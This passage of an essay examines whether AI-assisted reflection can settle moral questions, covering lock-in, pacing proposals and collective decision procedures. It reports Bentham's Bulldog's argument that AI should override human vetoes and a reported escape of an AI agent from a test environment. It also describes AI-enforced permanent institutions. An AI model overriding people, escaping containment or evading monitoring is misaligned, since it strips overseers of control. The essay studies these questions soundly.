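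Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, got a more pessimistic result. Their simulated reasoners considered cases one at a time. When a case conflicted with a principle, they could ignore their intuition, postpone the case, change the principle or tolerate more exceptions to it. The reasoners tended to diverge when they didn't influence one another, and could diverge even if they shared starting principles, intuitions and ways of handling conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely because their members influence one another. If that is right, agreement after a long public reflection would be weaker evidence that people had found the right answer, because they might only have grown used to each other's views. However, real people's views may be more stable than those of simulated reasoners, and neither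 model estimates how often the outcome of human reflection depends on the order in which people consider cases.

### Deciding how to reflect

AI could help people find out whether the order in which they read philosophers affects their conclusions. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser and a virtual world, where a copy of you could read the same philosophers in a different order. If the copy reached different conclusions, you would know that your own were partly accidental, but you still wouldn't know which order was better.

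Gloor points out that people have to make many such judgment calls before and during reflection. Loneliness may distort their thinking if they reflect alone, and affection may sway them if they invite friends. If they enhanced their minds, they would have to decide whether to trust the enhanced version. The adviser can't make these decisions neutrally, because philosophy requires a method and the adviser would have to start with one.

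Gloor asks why people who are competent to design their own reflection wouldn't also be competent to settle some moral questions at the start. Postponing a moral question can be risky, though supporters of deferral tend to see it as the cautious choice. Someone with a firm conviction may lose something she cares about if she leaves the question to a process she barely understands. Gloor still advises most people to stay at least moderately open-minded, since they may not know all the options yet, and thinks people without firm convictions have little to lose by reflecting further.

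Joe Carlsmith raised a related problem for the idea that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. He imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light around, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand. Carlsmith could create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have gone wrong while becoming so clever.

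To decide, Carlsmith would need to know which ways of idealising a person are legitimate. More information doesn't settle this, because someone who knew every fact would still have to decide how to weigh conflicting desires. His present preferences may not settle it either, since he can be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value. And if he asks what an idealised version of himself would choose, he reasons in a circle, like a group that tries to pick the best voting system by voting under the best voting system. He concludes that people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers but have to decide for themselves how far to follow them. Gloor agrees that people have to commit themselves at some point or accept that their values will stay partly undefined. An AI that predicts the result of someone's reflection therefore needs that person to say which way of reflecting it should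 assume.

### Reasons for optimism

Optimists can point to the moral progress of the last few centuries, in which many societies abolished slavery and extended civil rights. Perhaps whatever caused this will continue. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people with modern values will approve of the changes that led to those values, and that mistreated groups brought about much of this progress by campaigning for themselves. Chickens and people who don't exist can't campaign, and developers could design digital minds that never object to servitude. The second reply is more worrying for deferral, because many of the postponed questions are about beings like these.

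Better information should also help. People often disagree about legalising euthanasia, for instance, because they expect different consequences. AI could settle many such disputes and point out plain errors in reasoning. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think people agree today partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal. With advanced technology, people could pursue their ultimate goals directly. Someone who values only pleasure might choose a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which someone who values satisfied desires might consider a poor life.

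People may also agree now because they have thought little about morality so far. Two people who leave the same spot are still close together after walking ten metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. If reflection were a random walk, reflecting for 100 times as long would leave people 10 times as far apart, because the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time. Better information and arguments should make reflection less random than this, so unless there is nothing for people to converge on, the comparison is only weak evidence that they would diverge.

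A third hope is that abundance will make altruism cheap. Say a woman who spends *x* dollars on herself and *y* dollars on others gets satisfaction of

1,000,000 × ln(*x*) + *y*.

Once she has spent *x* dollars on herself, spending another dollar on herself adds 1,000,000/*x*, while a dollar spent on others always adds 1. She therefore spends her first million on herself and everything after that on others. With $2 million she gives away half, and with $1 billion she gives away 99.9%. If AI makes people millions of times richer, even those who care only weakly about others could spend most of their resources on them.

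Today's rich don't fit this pattern well. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This comparison may understate their generosity, since they reinvest most of their income and giving is a much larger share of what they spend. But some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to own galaxies as collector's items or to have more shrines than a rival. Even generous people could spend their money on a mistaken cause.

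### Trading instead of agreeing

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a future where only some people find the right view and care about it, and trade with everyone else. A rich collector can acquire most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, despite owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most other owners would rather have the money. Similarly, most people may care mainly about life near Earth, while a minority wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets the rest, both groups can have nearly everything they want.

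Trade works less well between people who each want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, two people who worship different gods may each have more to gain from trading with an environmentalist than with each other. People with the right view also need some power to trade with, and they won't have any if a small group that excludes them controls everything. A majority could also ban what they value.

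Threats could undo the benefits of trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Suppose people use 99% of resources well and 1% to carry out threats. If harms and benefits of the same size count equally, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of the best possible. If harms count 100 times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, worse than an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth and aren't sure that people with different values could agree on laws to prevent them.

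MacAskill once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

### Avoiding the worst answers

People may not need to find the best answer. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where Moorhouse took questions from readers, one reader asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target they will probably miss instead of continuing to improve society from wherever it is. Moorhouse told another reader that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than the present, and that its joy and freedom would be real.

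Reflection looks more promising by this standard. Carlsmith's idealised selves might all refuse to torture cats even if they disagreed about almost everything else. The twins disagree about the bridge, but neither would kill five people to save one. If AI-assisted reflection reliably rules out plans that nearly everyone would reject after thinking them through, it could prevent a great deal of harm even if people still disagree about what is best.

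But people also disagree about which answers are terrible. Some philosophers think an extra life makes the world better only if its happiness is above a certain level. They could regard a galaxy full of barely happy people as a disaster, while others, who add up everyone's happiness, might think it the best galaxy possible. People might also fail to notice that an answer is bad because they never considered its victims, just as most people have never thought about the suffering of wild animals.

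### Three positions on AI and moral error

In an online discussion, a commenter asked MacAskill which of three positions was closest to his own.

1. Even obedient AI might corrupt people's values or lead them to wrong conclusions. A sane world would pause AI for decades to work on the foundations of ethics. Since it won't, the best option is to make AI better at philosophy and hope that this is enough.
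2. Obedient AI won't corrupt people, and what is good for each person is what they would value on reflection. Giving everyone a share of the reachable universe and helping them trade should then lead to a future close to the best.
3. Obedient AI might corrupt ordinary people, but this matters little, because AI should answer the big questions itself. If it matches the best human philosophers on familiar problems, there is no reason to expect it to do worse than they would on unfamiliar ones.

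The second position is closest to deferral and shares the difficulties that Gloor and Carlsmith describe. In support of the third, the commenter argued that people shouldn't compare AI with an ideal long reflection, because the alternative during a rapid transition would be hurried decisions by political leaders who may be neither wise nor reflective. Wei Dai replied that AI systems might give different people very different answers, and wondered what answers about philosophy Elon Musk would get from Grok, his own AI model.

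### The case for handing decisions to AI

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog defends a version of the third position in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026). Under a handoff, AI systems would make high-stakes decisions themselves instead of advising human decision-makers. The systems would study moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result.

Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to have better character than people, because developers can aim for compassion and honesty and evolution didn't. AI should also become more capable, and it could respond to threats that develop too quickly for people to handle.

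An AI adviser could have all these qualities too. The argument for letting AI decide is that people would ignore true but unwelcome advice. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people wouldn't care much if a superintelligent AI announced that wild animal suffering was a moral emergency. People already make the moral changes they find easy, so they would tend to resist an AI's most important corrections. On this view, giving people a veto would let them block those corrections even though the AI had better judgment, like a beginner overruling the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

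If something is objectively best, the AI would pursue it. Otherwise it would look for a compromise. For example, if half of humanity would accept one theory of population ethics after reflection, 30% a second and 20% a third, the AI would act like a parliament with seats in those proportions. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future without moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the compromise's value.

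The handoff should wait until AI systems meet six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing other goals.
- They are good at philosophy, want to find the truth, and sometimes hold moral views that people don't.
- They remain willing to revise their values and don't try to make them permanent.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, and vastly superior to people before they take over most of them.
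- They have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have then advised people on high-stakes decisions for a time.

Bentham's Bulldog has several answers to the worry that handing control to digital minds would disenfranchise people. Nearly all future minds may be digital, and human rule might deny them any say. Giving them political rights would be one way to hand off control, since they would then outnumber human voters. Humans could keep control of the solar system and a large share of other resources. And democracy may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. Citing Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, Bentham's Bulldog concludes that a handoff would benefit at least billions of beings for every person who lost influence.

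That calculation assumes that digital minds matter, which is one of the main questions deferral leaves open. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even a small chance that they do is enough, given how many there could be. But digital minds will exist only if someone creates them, and a government that held off from making them while people reflected would disenfranchise none of them.

### Choosing which AI to trust

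The conditions for a handoff are hard to check. Running a company well is little evidence of skill at population ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. That could work when the AI gives arguments that philosophers recognise as good. But the AI is also supposed to reach conclusions that people reject, and philosophers can't tell from the disagreement alone whether it has noticed something they missed or made a mistake. Carlsen's skill at chess is easier to check because anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

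Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking the AI itself whether it has found an objective truth or merely something it approves of, once people have enough assurance about its philosophical skill. This approach depends on getting that assurance. Although answers in ethics are hard to check, Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a decent chance of building AI that can answer every hard ethical question, and that even an improved Claude would do better than people.

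Governments could also require the leading companies' AI systems to agree before acting, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes. This would make it harder for one company to impose its own interests, but it would do less to catch an error that all the systems shared. Consulting several AI advisers has the same weakness.

Choosing an AI is a value judgment. Two examiners who agree about everything an AI has said may disagree about whether it has good character, because one admires loyalty to family and the other impartial concern for strangers. They could ask another AI to decide, but they would first have to agree on which one. People who hand value questions to an AI would therefore still rely on their own values when they chose it, probably before they had done much of the reflection that postponing those questions was meant to allow.

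How much the choice of AI system matters depends on why people might converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humans would all converge on one view while AI systems and aliens reached others, because shared human preferences are too weak to determine every detail. If something like the strength of the arguments led people to the same view, it would probably lead a well-designed AI there too, and the choice between careful AI systems would matter less. If nothing led people to the same view, different AI systems could reach different conclusions, and the system people chose would largely determine the conclusion they reached.

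Supporters of a handoff can fairly say that voters already trust leaders whose judgment they can't fully check, but voters can also remove those leaders. Bentham's Bulldog would ideally keep a legal way for humans to take power back, similar to a constitutional convention. To use it, people would have to trust their own judgment over the AI's. If the AI planned to fill most of space with tiny, blissful minds and nearly everyone hated the idea, they would have to decide whether the AI had made a mistake or they were rejecting a truth they disliked.

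## Irreversible choices that arrive before reflection is finished

A legal right to take power back from AI is worth little if people can no longer exercise it. Supporters of deferral have the same worry about every large question they postpone, that the answer will come too late for people to act on it. Some choices that would remove people's ability to act may come up within years.

A choice is irreversible if people later can't or won't restore what mattered about the earlier situation. The obstacle may be physical. Suppose a ship leaves for a distant galaxy at 90% of the speed of light, and people on Earth change their minds ten years later. A second ship with the same top speed will never catch it. The obstacle may also be political. A radio message sent when people changed their minds would reach the ship 90 years later, but by then the crew may have declared independence and refuse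 to turn round. Or the obstacle may be psychological. If the crew's children grew up believing that settling the galaxy was a sacred duty, they would not want to undo the choice.

### Reversible according to whom?

In the 2018 discussion of Christiano's definition of alignment, one participant suggested that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until people understood them. Wei Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions those were before it knew what people valued. Nobody can reverse all the consequences of an action, since even boiling a kettle releases heat that no one will recover. Dai suggested that people call an action reversible when they can undo its effect on what they care about.

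An AI that promises to take only reversible steps already needs some idea of what matters to judge which steps are reversible. Suppose a company fells an old forest and replants it. Someone who cares about timber will have the forest back in 80 years, but someone who cares about a beetle that lived only in the oldest trees will see a permanent loss, as will someone who cares about each animal that died. These people can agree on every fact about the forest and still disagree about whether the company has undone the damage.

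Dai thought the rule might work if the AI were only slightly unsure about people's values, because it could then avoid anything that any of the few plausible candidates counted as an irreversible loss. With many candidates, the AI could do very little. Suppose it considers 20 moral views, and each independently has a 10% chance of ruling out any given ordinary action. If a single view can stop the AI, it can take only about 12% of ordinary actions (0.9^20). If stopping it takes at least ten views, it will reject only about one ordinary action in 140,000, but it will also ignore the beetle whenever only a few views place value on it.

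The looser rule is still useful, because people who disagree about beetles agree about some other acts. Human extinction, releasing self-copying spacecraft that nobody can recall, and giving one person power that no one can ever remove are all irreversible on nearly every moral view. These acts would leave people unable to pursue almost any goal, including finding out what to value. An AI could treat them as off limits without a theory of population ethics. Dai's objection still applies fully to acts outside this group, and several choices people may soon face fall partly outside it.

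### Claiming resources in space

Distant stars will still be there in a century, so the pressure to claim them early comes mainly from rivals. A country that would be willing to wait may launch anyway if it expects another country to take everything within reach.

One country might be able to decide this alone. In a Forethought podcast, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the US could then lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back, for example by jamming.

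A race to claim space would divide it in favour of whoever arrived first. People not yet born would get only what the winners left them, and the winners would also decide whether to fill their territory with happy minds or factories, or leave it empty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to claim sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies, but a state can withdraw with a year's notice. A 2015 US law lets American companies own the material they extract, such as water from an asteroid, but not the asteroid itself.

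### Creating digital minds and fixing their legal status

A company could create digital minds by accident if a technique that made its products more capable also made them conscious. Competition would push the company to use the technique before anyone knew it had this effect. A single developer could therefore settle in practice whether such beings should exist, with customer demand determining how many are created.

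A state's decision to grant or deny rights to digital minds could become hard to reverse. If a state gave every copy a vote and the copies doubled each month, 1,000 digital citizens would outnumber 100 million human voters in 17 months. Humans could hardly withdraw the right after that. If the state gave them no rights, companies might build industries on their unpaid work and then lobby against reform.

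Utah passed a law in 2024 barring its government from recognising an AI as a legal person, and Idaho ruled out AI personhood in 2022. Legislators in both states can still repeal these laws, but it is less clear what should replace them. In an 80,000 Hours interview about rapid AI progress, MacAskill complained that there was no vision of how to coexist ethically with AIs. He said that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what that good society looks like.

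### Editing motives and designing successors

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks people will probably be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, whose minds are stored as code, but advances in neuroscience might eventually allow it for everyone else. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind. A party member could prove her loyalty by giving herself an irrevocable preference for the party.

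Anyone could change their own desires in this way without a government order. Social pressure could force the decision early, since a group member who refused might look disloyal. Each change would settle, for that person, a question that was supposed to stay open during reflection. Some changes would also include a desire not to reverse them. In MacAskill's example, someone chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire.

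People could also lock in their successors' values. MacAskill thinks most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences someone has designed. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens designed to approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might give the next generation today's moral opinions. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, designing the young to agree with their elders could end it.

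Many countries forbid heritable changes to human embryos, but developers already choose the values of their AI models. These choices are easy to reverse as long as people control the training, because developers can retrain a model next month.

### Giving AI control that people can't take back

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in November 2026 that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). He and the company's president, Greg Brockman, agree that handing over control would be a "terrible idea".

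A government might deliberately hand control to AI if it feared missile attacks too fast for its generals to handle. A country could also lose control by accident, through decisions that look like good management. Suppose an electricity company lets AI balance its grid, then plan repairs, then design the equipment. Each step saves money, and the managers keep the authority to switch the AI off. After 15 years, nobody left at the company knows how to run the grid without it, so the managers have lost control without ever deciding to give it up. If hospitals, banks and armies do the same, the country as a whole will have lost control too.

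This would settle whether people should have the final say even when AI has better judgment. OpenAI's leaders have said they should, though supporters of a handoff disagree. Anthropic puts human oversight first for now, but either company could change its policy.

### How an early choice could last

*AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in at a given time if people had good reason to be unsure before then how it would turn out in the long run, and much less reason afterwards. MacAskill prefers this to defining lock-in as values or institutions becoming so entrenched that later people cannot change them, because rulers who are free to change course may never want to. Under the report's definition, a locked-in feature can keep changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world,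 its system of government might keep evolving for centuries, but which country won could still narrow the range of long-run outcomes.

Past rulers had little power over the distant future because they died, couldn't choose the next generation's values, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could make such institutions possible. Forethought's essay explains how a dominant power could use AI to make a constitution permanent.

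1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets this AI run the country, or makes every military and police AI obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

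Copying makes such an institution very durable. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and engineers compare the copies annually and restore any that differ from the majority. With five copies, a majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With 15 copies, this would happen about once in 1.7 trillion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so a war that destroyed every site, or a flaw in the original, could end the arrangement much sooner.

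The institution would also have enforcers who never refuse an order. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may rebel. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without interference from abroad, that regime could have lasted indefinitely.

Interference from abroad is less likely if one country gets ahead early. Suppose two countries' economies double every year once AI does the work, but one country starts two years before the other. The first country's economy will always be four times as large, and that country might use its lead to stop its rival from growing at all. Lock-in can also happen without conquest. MacAskill thinks two countries could have AI enforce a treaty between them forever, and that both might want some such treaties to avoid war.

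It is uncertain how likely any of this is. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked a detailed technical report. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later wrote such a report. Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would not rule for ever, because it would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. People could still have to live under its rule until then.

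MacAskill is not confident that these changes will happen, but he expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. The constitutional scheme works only if developers can make AI pursue the goal they give it. Postponing value questions safely requires nearly the same ability, so research that would make this possible would also help a ruler answer those questions permanently.

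### Rules for holding options open

In the model of waiting, people gain from anything that lowers *h*, the yearly chance that their options close. Several rules could lower it, and each suits some of the four choices better than others.

A moratorium forbids a step until some condition is met. It suits steps that are easy to see, such as launching a large ship, but works less well for creating digital minds, which a company can do in an ordinary data centre. It also needs an enforcer, which was part of Hanson's complaint about the long reflection. The enforcer might be hard to dissolve when the moratorium ends.

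An expiry date means that those who want to keep a commitment must win support for it again. If a mining claim on the Moon lapses after 20 years, its holder needs enough support to renew it, rather than its opponents needing enough to repeal it. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) recommends explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. They protect less when the first decision makes its winners powerful enough to control the renewal, and they can be cruel when applied to rights, since a digital person whose citizenship was about to lapse could hardly plan a life. An edit to someone's motives would have to wear off before they decided whether to renew it, because a person edited to be loyal to a party would otherwise always vote to stay loyal.

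Small trials let people learn before they commit. A government could allow one settlement on Mars, or let AI run one town's water supply while engineers practise running it by hand each month. But a trial with 100 digital minds is not reversible for those minds, and it might reveal little about a society with billions of them.

People could also use some resources now and reserve the rest. If settlers could go only half as far as ships can eventually reach, they would have access to an eighth of the volume, leaving seven-eighths for later generations to allocate. This is probably the rule for space that requires the least sacrifice, because an eighth would be more than anyone could use for a very long time. It doesn't help with the other choices, where the danger doesn't come from using up resources.

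### A ban on digital minds and a dying patient

Suppose a government bans digital minds for ten years while researchers study consciousness. In the third year, doctors learn to scan a brain and run an accurate simulation of it. A woman with a few weeks to live asks them to scan hers. Under the ban they have to refuse, and she dies. The government can lift the ban seven years later, but by then it is too late to scan her brain.

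Whether the ban prevented the woman from surviving depends on whether the simulation would have been her or only a copy that remembered being her. Philosophers disagree about this. By enforcing the ban, the government acts as though the simulation would not have saved her, or as though other dangers outweighed her life. At the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, about 430 million people would die in the seven years between the invention of the scan and the end of the ban. If one in 1,000 of them would have chosen a scan, and a scan preserves a person, the ban would prevent about 430,000 people from surviving.

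The government could exempt dying people from the ban. It would then have to decide at once whether the simulated patients could vote, own property or make copies of themselves, the questions the ban was meant to postpone. Or it could store the scans without running them until the research was finished. This might still save the patients, but their families would have to wait without knowing whether the scans were people or data. The ban may still be right, because wrongly allowing simulations could create billions of suffering minds. But its supporters have to defend it on moral grounds, because it isn't neutral.

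### Proposals to slow the frontier

Rules for each choice would be easier to agree on if AI advanced more slowly. In late 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies began to discuss "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes this as choosing the speed of AI progress according to how well institutions are coping, rather than halting it. Leicht thinks governments will probably try pacing, but that nobody yet knows what it would involve.

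In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Their reason, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, obedience alone would not keep people's options open.

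OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. If a model typically gives the next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. But the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, concludes that it amounts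 to having no limits. That goes too far if labs really stop when they can't demonstrate safeguards, but so far each lab would judge its own safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity. He also wrote that AI must not improve itself repeatedly without human oversight. But loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. Developers could also alter the figure by changing how they train or test, and a limit might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

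oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 on an index of capabilities where o3 scored 149. A limit between those two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Kaplan would track several things instead, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

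Kaplan's colleague Dario Amodei has also proposed principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include a speed limit on AI that improves itself, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators would do some of the checking that OpenAI's proposal lacks. Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's proposal but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

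Pacing would give people more time before they faced the four choices, but none of these measures tracks whether people use that time to reflect. A lab could pass the threshold by showing that it can monitor its models, even if nobody had learned anything new about whether those models can suffer. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That is also partly a value question, and people would have to start answering it at the first threshold.

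## Whose deliberation should settle the questions

Altman and Brockman would leave their question to society, but society can't answer it unless particular people decide on its behalf. Obedient AI doesn't determine who those people are, because it serves whoever directs it, whether that is a parliament that wants help reflecting or a general who has taken it over. A participant in an online discussion compared the problem to Russian dolls. Once engineers have made an AI trustworthy, they have to worry about whether the company or state that gives it orders is trustworthy too.

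How much this matters depends on what the AI can do. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, think there may be nothing wrong with a personal assistant following one person's preferences if it can significantly affect only that person. A system able to shape humanity's whole future shouldn't be subject to anyone's whims. For systems in between, such as an AI that acts for a corporation, they suggest combining the preferences of those with a stake in the result.

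### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the task of combining people's views into three choices: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum was writing about AI designed to follow society's values, but anyone who organises a public reflection faces the same choices. The organisers can't leave these choices to the reflection itself, because somebody has to decide who comes to the first meeting. American women, for example, got the vote only after men had voted to extend it to them.

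Giving standing to everyone alive leaves out future generations, who could vastly outnumber the present one. It is also unclear which living people should take part, since about a quarter are under 15. Most people would exclude serial killers, but societies have often changed their minds about who is too mad or too dangerous to be heard. Baum also imagines robots that learn how to run a farm only from its managers. They might treat the animals worse than today's farmhands do, since some farmhands feel sympathy for the animals.

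Measuring people's views is hard because they don't have one consistent set. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found yearly rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit ten years from now is worth nearly twice as much as the same benefit today, while at an infinite rate the future benefit is worth nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers asked the question.

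Asking people what they would think after reflection doesn't remove the difficulty. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded that creating people can harm them but never benefit them, so humanity should die out. Baum suspects that Benatar didn't want extinction before he reflected on it, and thinks reflection led him to a worse view. Organisers would also have to decide whether people should reflect alone or with others, a choice Gloor describes.

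Combining people's views can go wrong even when all the views are known. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so a few persistent users taught it obscenities that most people didn't want. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution is always forbidden and another thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive, no compromise can fully respect both views.

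### Who could decide

Individual users have the best claim to decide about their own lives, such as whether to have a child, because they know those lives best and their mistakes needn't bind other people. But no user can reasonably decide alone, even with an AI's help, whether to fill a galaxy with people.

AI companies understand their systems and can change them within weeks, but the public can't vote these companies out, and some answers would cost them money. A company that rents out digital workers, for example, has an obvious reason to conclude that those workers have no rights. An elected government can enforce its decisions, and voters can remove it, but it answers only to its own citizens. Even a perfectly democratic American decision about space would leave out about 96% of the world's people.

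A citizens' assembly, like a deliberative poll, gives a random sample of the public time to study a question. Its members don't need to win re-election or raise money. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in a wide range of circumstances, and the next year 66% of voters supported ending the constitutional ban. But, as in those polls, the organisers choose the briefing material, and a small sample can be unrepresentative by chance. If the public is evenly divided, about one in 20 assemblies of 99 people will have at least 60 members on the same side.

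The argument for consulting all living people is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Some supporters add that large crowds decide well, but Baum points out that judging this requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. Combining everyone's wishes is also difficult in practice. In an online exchange, one participant argued that an AI able to balance one person's conflicting wishes could also balance many people's. Another replied that a single user can tell an AI to shut down when something goes wrong, while humanity has no shared wish that specific.

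Moral experts may see implications that others miss. One commenter proposed searching worldwide for philosophical talent, using a test to select the best candidates, and housing them in a secluded institute, free of public pressure. To keep them honest, 20 groups would work separately, and after 30 years society would act on the conclusions of one group chosen at random. The weak point is the test, which would favour people who resemble already admired philosophers, because its designers would check it against existing judgments of which philosophers are good.

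The argument for giving future people, animals and digital minds representatives is that they may have the most at stake. But nobody can ask an unborn person or a hen what it wants. One advocate for hens might request larger cages while another demanded an end to farming, and the hens couldn't replace an advocate who represented them badly. Digital minds might be able to speak for themselves, though their developers would have shaped what they say. A legislature could give digital minds a fixed number of seats so that they wouldn't gain votes by copying themselves, but human legislators would have to pick the number.

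None of these candidates suits every question. The case for including many countries and some representatives of people who are absent is strongest for permanent decisions about space, because anyone left out can't correct those decisions afterwards.

### One population and six procedures

Suppose people have to decide what to do with 100 distant galaxies. After reflection, they remain split 50, 30 and 20 per cent among three views of population ethics, as in Bentham's Bulldog's example of a handoff.

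- The cautious group (50%) thinks nobody benefits from being created, but a miserable life is bad, and any large population will contain some.
- The total group (30%) adds up everyone's happiness and wants as many people as possible, even if each is only slightly happy.
- The threshold group (20%) thinks an extra life makes the world better only if it is very happy.

They could leave the galaxies empty, create a "spacious" civilisation of fewer people with excellent lives, or create a "crowded" one with vast numbers of slightly happy people. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how each group rates the plans.

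| Plan | Cautious (50%) | Total (30%) | Threshold (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Spacious | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Crowded | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If each person votes for one plan and the plan with the most votes wins, the galaxies stay empty. But half the population prefers the spacious plan to empty galaxies, so a vote between only those two would end in a tie.

People could instead vote by rating every plan. The spacious plan would then win with an average of 76, against 58 for empty and 30 for crowded. This assumes that a rating of 70 means the same to everyone and that people rate honestly. If the cautious group dishonestly rated the spacious plan 0, its average would fall to 41 and the empty plan would win. A commenter suggested giving each person an AI lawyer, so that nobody would gain from being a better negotiator. Wei Dai answered that the lawyers would have the same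 incentive to exaggerate as their clients.

With other rankings, majority voting may produce no clear winner. Suppose three equal groups rank the plans from best to worst. The first ranks them empty, spacious, crowded; the second spacious, crowded, empty; and the third crowded, empty, spacious. Two-thirds of people then prefer empty to spacious, two-thirds prefer spacious to crowded, and two-thirds prefer crowded to empty. Whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French theorist who described it in 1785.

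#### A moral parliament

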